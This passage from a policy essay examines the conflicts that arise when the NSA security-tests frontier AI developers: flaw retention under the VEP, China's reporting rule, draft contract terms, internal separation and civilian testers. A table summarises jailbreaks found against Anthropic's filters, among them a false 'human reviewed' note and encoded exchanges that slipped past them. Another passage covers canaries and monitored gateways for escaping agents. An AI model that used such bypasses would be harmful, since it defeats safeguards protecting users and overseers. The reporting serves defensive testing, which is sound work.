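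Some of these events also suggest that developers have some bargaining power when agencies badly want their models. The NSA went on using Mythos after the designation because it wanted the model, and Anthropic held to its exclusions. OpenAI took on work for the department after the talks with Anthropic broke down, and the department accepted safety clauses that OpenAI later added to its agreement. That bargaining power shrinks as Cyber Command and others make it easier to switch suppliers.

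A developer can therefore refuse an NSA test without breaking any law, but it can't treat the request as an ordinary business proposal, because the same government buys its products, can restrict who uses them, and uses a secret benchmark to decide which of its models need special attention. A company that doubted the testers' motives might agree to a test but show them less, which would make the result less useful to both sides.

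### China's reporting rule

China gives companies less choice about disclosing unpatched flaws. Since 1 September 2021, firms that supply network products there have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The ministry shares the reports with a police notification centre and the national computer emergency team. The rule also forbids people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

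The authorities have shown that they expect companies to report. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The following month the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

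The evidence that Chinese intelligence uses these reports is substantial but indirect. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days over the previous year, and thought this probably reflected the rule's first full year. Other explanations are possible, such as better detection or more investment in hacking. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the emergency team shared flaws with partners that included a company with links to military hacking and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Flaws that vendors report can therefore reach the spies, but this does not show that a particular flaw did so and was then used in an attack.

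Unlike Chinese companies, US vendors don't have to tell the government about flaws in their products. Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the VEP starts from a preference for telling the vendor. The Chinese ministry that receives companies' reports sets no deadline for the intelligence service to stop using what it learns from them, whereas the American board must review retained flaws every year. But that review doesn't cover flaws that vendors already know about, which are the ones the Chinese rule collects. For those flaws, the main American protections are that companies can decline to share them or set conditions on sharing.

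Those protections may matter to foreign companies too. In 2025 Microsoft restricted early warnings about flaws for partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state, after suspicions that a leak from its warning programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint software. Similarly, a European software maker that believed an American AI developer was passing unpatched flaws to the NSA, even voluntarily, might stop letting that developer's models examine its code.

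## Safeguards that could separate testing from exploitation

A developer that wants an offensive agency's skill can set conditions before letting the agency into its network. The closest published proposal comes from Mitch and colleagues at RAND, who suggested giving AI companies wider access to government testers. They expected companies to hesitate over trade secrets, customers' privacy and disruption, and to fear that a bad result would bring more government scrutiny. They recommended that the two sides agree on the test's goals and limits beforehand and "set expectations for how findings may be shared". They did not draft terms or discuss the possibility that an agency might prefer not to share its findings.

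### Terms a developer could ask for

The wording in this table is a draft and does not come from any known contract. The third column gives the conflict that each term addresses.

| Term | Draft wording | Conflict | Main cost | How the developer could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Within one day, the team will tell the developer about every weakness it finds or uses, in enough detail to repeat the attack. This includes flaws that another part of the agency already knew. | Keeping flaws | The agency loses useful flaws and may send a weaker team | Record the test and compare the recordings with the report |
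| Telling vendors | The developer may tell the maker of an affected product at any time. If the maker has not heard within seven business days, the team will tell it. | Keeping flaws | The agency loses foreign access as other customers install the update | Ask the vendor |
| Starting behind each barrier | The team will make at least one attempt from behind each main barrier, as if it had already broken through. | Keeping flaws | A longer test | The developer grants the access itself |
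| Limits on use | The agency will use its access, and whatever it learns, only to help the developer and affected vendors defend themselves. | Using access | The agency gives up intelligence it might lawfully have gathered | Very hard once the team has left |
| Deletion | The team will work on the developer's computers, take away only the agreed report, and delete everything else within 30 days. | Using access | Slower work, and the agency may not want its secret tools on those computers | Inspect the computers and their logs |

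Suppose the NSA accepts these terms. Its team breaks out of a virtual machine and copies a dummy file that stands in for the model weights. Within a day, the developer learns how the team did it, moves the real weights to separate servers and reports the flaw to the company that makes the virtualisation software. The board can then no longer keep the flaw secret, and the NSA loses this way into foreign data centres as they install the update.

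The seven-day deadline also guards against the developer keeping quiet. Once its own weights are safe, the developer might not want to embarrass a supplier or admit that testers got in, and the supplier's other customers would remain exposed.

The agency could still defeat these terms by classifying the details. The agreement should therefore state that flaws in the developer's systems and in commercial products will be unclassified, even if the team's methods of finding them stay secret. The NSA's signature may not bind the board, so the White House official who oversees the process could also sign, though the developer may not be able to find out who that is.

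The agreement would be hard to enforce in court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to decide part of a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft because doing so would have exposed military secrets. The Court left both sides roughly where they had been before they sued. A lawsuit about which flaws the NSA was keeping could end the same way. Outside court, the developer could refuse further tests and warn other companies, so it should not sign a secrecy clause that stops it from revealing that the agency broke the agreement.

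### If the agency already held the flaw

If the NSA held the virtualisation flaw before the test, the full-disclosure term applies only when the team uses the flaw or finds it again. The agency's managers could leave the flaw out of the test without breaking any term.

Requiring the agency to announce such omissions would not help much. A warning that it had left something out of its work on the virtualisation software would nearly give the secret away, and developers would learn nothing from a standard warning attached to every test.

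The term that lets the team start behind each barrier works better because the agency doesn't have to reveal anything. If the team reaches the weights from a server the developer handed over, the developer learns that only one barrier protected the weights and can add another. But other customers of the virtualisation software don't benefit, because the flaw remains secret.

The government could consider those customers by reviewing its retained flaws before the test. The developer would give the VEP's secretariat a list of the software that protects its weights, and the board would reconsider any retained flaws in those products, counting the theft of a frontier model among the possible harms. The public charter contains no such procedure. The review would also give the NSA, which runs the secretariat, an inventory of the developer's defences, and the developer might never learn the result.

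### Detecting an incomplete report

Testers who use a flaw usually leave traces. The developer can record its network traffic and the commands run on its servers. Its engineers can then check whether the testers' report explains how they got from each point to the next.

A "purple team" exercise, in which the government's testers work alongside the company's defenders, who watch the attack as it happens, would make it harder still to hide a flaw. Mitch and colleagues suggest this as a first step to build trust. The exercise is less realistic because it doesn't test whether the defenders would notice an intruder they weren't expecting. The defenders also see only what the testers do in front of them, so a tester who noticed a flaw while reading code could keep quiet about it.

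The developer could also hire a private firm to test the same systems and compare the two reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm finds 12 weaknesses in the developer's own code and settings and eight in products it bought. The NSA's report contains nine of the 12 but only one of the eight. If the agency had picked ten of the 20 at random, the chance of including at most one of the eight would be about 1 percent. The developer would have good reason to ask why the agency reported so few of the weaknesses in purchased products, which are the ones it would most like to keep for itself.

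The explanation could be innocent, since the private firm might be better at examining bought products. The comparison would also miss any flaw that only the NSA was skilled enough to find, which is the kind the agency would most want to keep.

Limits on use are harder to check than disclosure. The Vanguard USA describes two techniques in the October guidance on AI agents that escape their restrictions. Developers are to place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. A developer could use both on human testers, for example by planting fake customer records that no tester has a reason to open. But a decoy can't send an alarm from an isolated classified network, and a strict gateway would hinder a team trying to imitate a stealthy intruder.

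Keeping sensitive data away from the testers is safer than relying on them to delete it later. The developer can use dummy weights and invented customer conversations, so that a successful break-in exposes no real weights or conversations. Federal law restricts agencies from destroying their own records, which could make a promise of deletion hard to keep once the data is in the agency's files. Even with these precautions, the testers would still remember what they learned about the network.

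### Separation inside the agency

What testers remember is less of a problem if they don't work with the agency's hackers. In 2013, after the first leaks from Edward Snowden, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies proposed a much stronger separation in the White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*. The group proposed making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also proposed separating US Cyber Command from the NSA, so that one person would no longer lead both.

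The NSA (2016), by contrast, announced a reorganisation, NSA21, that merged the operational parts of its spying and defensive sides into a single Directorate of Operations. About 3,000 defensive staff were to join the agency's spies there, according to MeriTalk's *The Driving Forces Behind NSA’s Reorganization*. Michael Rogers, then the director, complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between its two sides, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016) reported.

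emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) pointed out that the group had described the defensive directorate as "not engaged in activities related to foreign intelligence". Curtis Dukes, who ran the directorate, promised that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. Farrell, in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That’s going to hurt its credibility*, thought the merger made sense internally, because spying and protecting networks from spies are similar work, but expected outsiders to trust the agency less. An NSA veteran made much the same argument in The Christian Science Monitor's *How NSA reorganization could squander remaining trust*.

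In October 2019 the NSA opened a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave its defensive work a prominent leader again. The agency presented the directorate as a way to unite its foreign intelligence and cyber defence missions, so the change did not restore the old separation. Three months later the NSA publicly took credit for reporting the Windows certificate flaw. A more influential defensive chief may have contributed to that disclosure, but one case is not enough evidence that the reorganisation caused it.

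Mitch and colleagues write that the NSA's AI Security Center, which is to arrange partnerships with developers, is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, on the agency's defensive side. An AI developer would therefore probably deal with defensive staff. No public source establishes who else in the agency could read their records.

Britain chose a middle course in 2016, when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as part of GCHQ. The NCSC has its own chief executive and public identity. It also has a leading role in deciding which flaws Britain discloses, so its defenders have more authority than the NSA's defenders have in the VEP. But the NCSC still belongs to an intelligence agency, and the Huawei evaluation centre it supervised could delay telling Huawei about the most serious flaws.

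An agency that tests AI developers could separate only the test team from the rest of its staff. The team would keep its records on a separate system that logged everyone who opened them, and its members would not move to offensive work for, say, two years. This would address both conflicts, since the testers would have less reason to keep a flaw secret and fewer chances to pass on what they learned about the developer's network.

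The main drawback of separating the testers from the agency's hackers is that the testers would be less skilled. Letting the hackers brief the testers, but not the reverse, could preserve some of the testers' knowledge of current attack methods. But if the testers had promised to report every flaw they used, the hackers would probably leave out any they hoped to keep for their own use. The developer would also have no way to check that the agency was enforcing the separation.

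### Checks from outside the agency

An inspector general, an official who audits a department and is partly independent of its leaders, could do the inspection instead. Gaudion recommended an annual audit of VEP decisions by the inspector general for the intelligence community or, preferably, the one at the Department of Homeland Security. The audit would also cover how each agency chooses which flaws to submit. For a security test, an auditor could address both conflicts by comparing the team's notes with the report the developer received and checking who had opened the records. The auditors would need security clearances and considerable technical skill, and the developer would usually have to accept their conclusion without seeing the evidence.

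Gaudion also wanted the government to tell Congress how many flaws it retains, why, and for how long, and to give details of those that agencies exclude from review. Congress would also learn how many flaws each agency buys and what it pays. These figures would help Congress judge the whole process, but they would not show what happened after a particular test. A more useful figure for developers would be the number of retained flaws that agencies first found while testing private companies. If every such test had a full-disclosure agreement, that number should be zero. Publishing this number would not reveal any flaws, and an inspector general could check it.

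The PATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2017, would have written the VEP into law and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of its board. Congress did not pass it. Gaudion opposed putting the process into law because she thought fixed rules would go out of date, and preferred an executive order. A developer might still prefer a law, since a president can withdraw an executive order after the developer has let the testers in.

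Gaudion's proposal to move the secretariat to CISA would remove the VEP's records from the agency with the most to gain from secrecy. The move would take time and staff, and it would not help with flaws that the testers never submitted to the VEP.

She also suggested giving industry a voice in the board's decisions, citing the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's work on "secrecy surrogates", outsiders who take part in classified decisions and act as a check on government. In a test, an employee of the developer with a security clearance could fill this role by sitting with the team, reading its notes and confirming that the report was complete. The government would have to trust that person with its methods, and the developer would have to accept that the employee couldn't explain everything to colleagues.

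The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls on the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the classified benchmark that the NSA helps to build under Executive Order 14409. It names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor would take more time and money, and it leaves the final decision to the government.

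These centres would be independent of AI developers but much less independent of the NSA, because they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. Ernst & Young's audits of the Huawei evaluation centre similarly checked its independence from Huawei but not from GCHQ. The proposal also deals with how the government measures models, so it would not address either conflict in a security test unless the centres also audited the testers.

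### What civilian testers have found

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have no foreign intelligence mission of their own. In 2024 CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements that gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The table draws on the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

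| System and testers | What the testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Two software flaws that, combined with a hijacking technique, let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed the problem within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (AI Security Institute) | More than a dozen detailed reports, including settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation | Changed the product's settings, improved enforcement and retrained some filters |
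| Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks (both) | A false note claiming that a human had reviewed the content could get past the filters | Patched the weakness |
| The same filters (both) | A jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them | Redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that jailbreak |
| The same filters (both) | An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked broadly | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

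CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent attack to OpenAI immediately. The British testers repeatedly attacked a prototype, waited for OpenAI to strengthen it and attacked again, meeting with the company about once a week. By the end, developing an attack that worked broadly required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

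These accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsible. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports the general picture but refers readers to the companies for details. Still, the record is good evidence that civilian testers will report useful findings quickly. These were easy cases, though, because each developer owned the faulty product and could fix it.

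Even CAISI would find the virtualisation flaw harder to handle. The VEP's charter binds civilian officials too, so a CAISI tester who found the flaw might have to submit it to the board unless the exception for rapid disclosure applied. A civilian tester has no reason to hide a finding from the developer, but the government could still decide to keep it from the vendor. A developer would therefore have reason to ask civilian testers for a full-disclosure agreement too.

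The civilian testers also received a lot of sensitive information. Anthropic gave them details of how its safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses and models with no safeguards at all. OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies also shared training data, although neither company's own account mentions this. The AI Security Institute says its work is meant to help developers and inform governments about AI's risks, so it shares some of what it learns. Limits on use would have to cover any agency that received the information.

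In all of these tests, the testers attacked products and safeguards with the developer's help. They did not imitate a state breaking into a developer's network, and did not try to steal model weights, recruit an employee or get into internal servers. Their success therefore does not show that they could do the work some people want the NSA to do.

### Whether CAISI's taskforce restores the conflict

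CAISI can bring in people from national security agencies through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. When the Commerce Department set up the taskforce in 2024, its members included the NSA. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let evaluators from across government take part and allow testing in classified settings.

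Letting NSA employees join CAISI evaluations could restore part of the conflict of interest. An employee might gain experience with a model that has reduced safeguards, learn how its developer restricts it, and then return to the agency. CAISI could reduce this risk by requiring visiting staff to follow CAISI's limits on use, keeping the model on computers it controls, and giving the developer a list of everyone who took part. If visitors could take a copy of the model or their notes back to their agency, CAISI's civilian status would do little to protect the developer.

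The public can't read the terms of these agreements, though the developers that sign them presumably can. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI's testing standards were unclear and that its parent agency had removed the press release announcing the new agreements. No public account shows NSA staff using the taskforce to gather intelligence.

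CAISI's independence has also become less certain. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared it would politicise the findings. A developer that could not tell who was directing the testers would find it harder to treat the centre as a neutral alternative to the NSA.

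CISA has come closer to doing the work developers would want from the NSA. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise in which its red team imitated a sophisticated state attacker, broke into a federal civilian agency's network and looked for ways into other systems. CISA has also offered such tests free to private organisations, and it has no foreign intelligence mission. But the government cut the team's staff in early 2025, so a frontier developer that wanted such a civilian test might have to wait for the government to rebuild the team.
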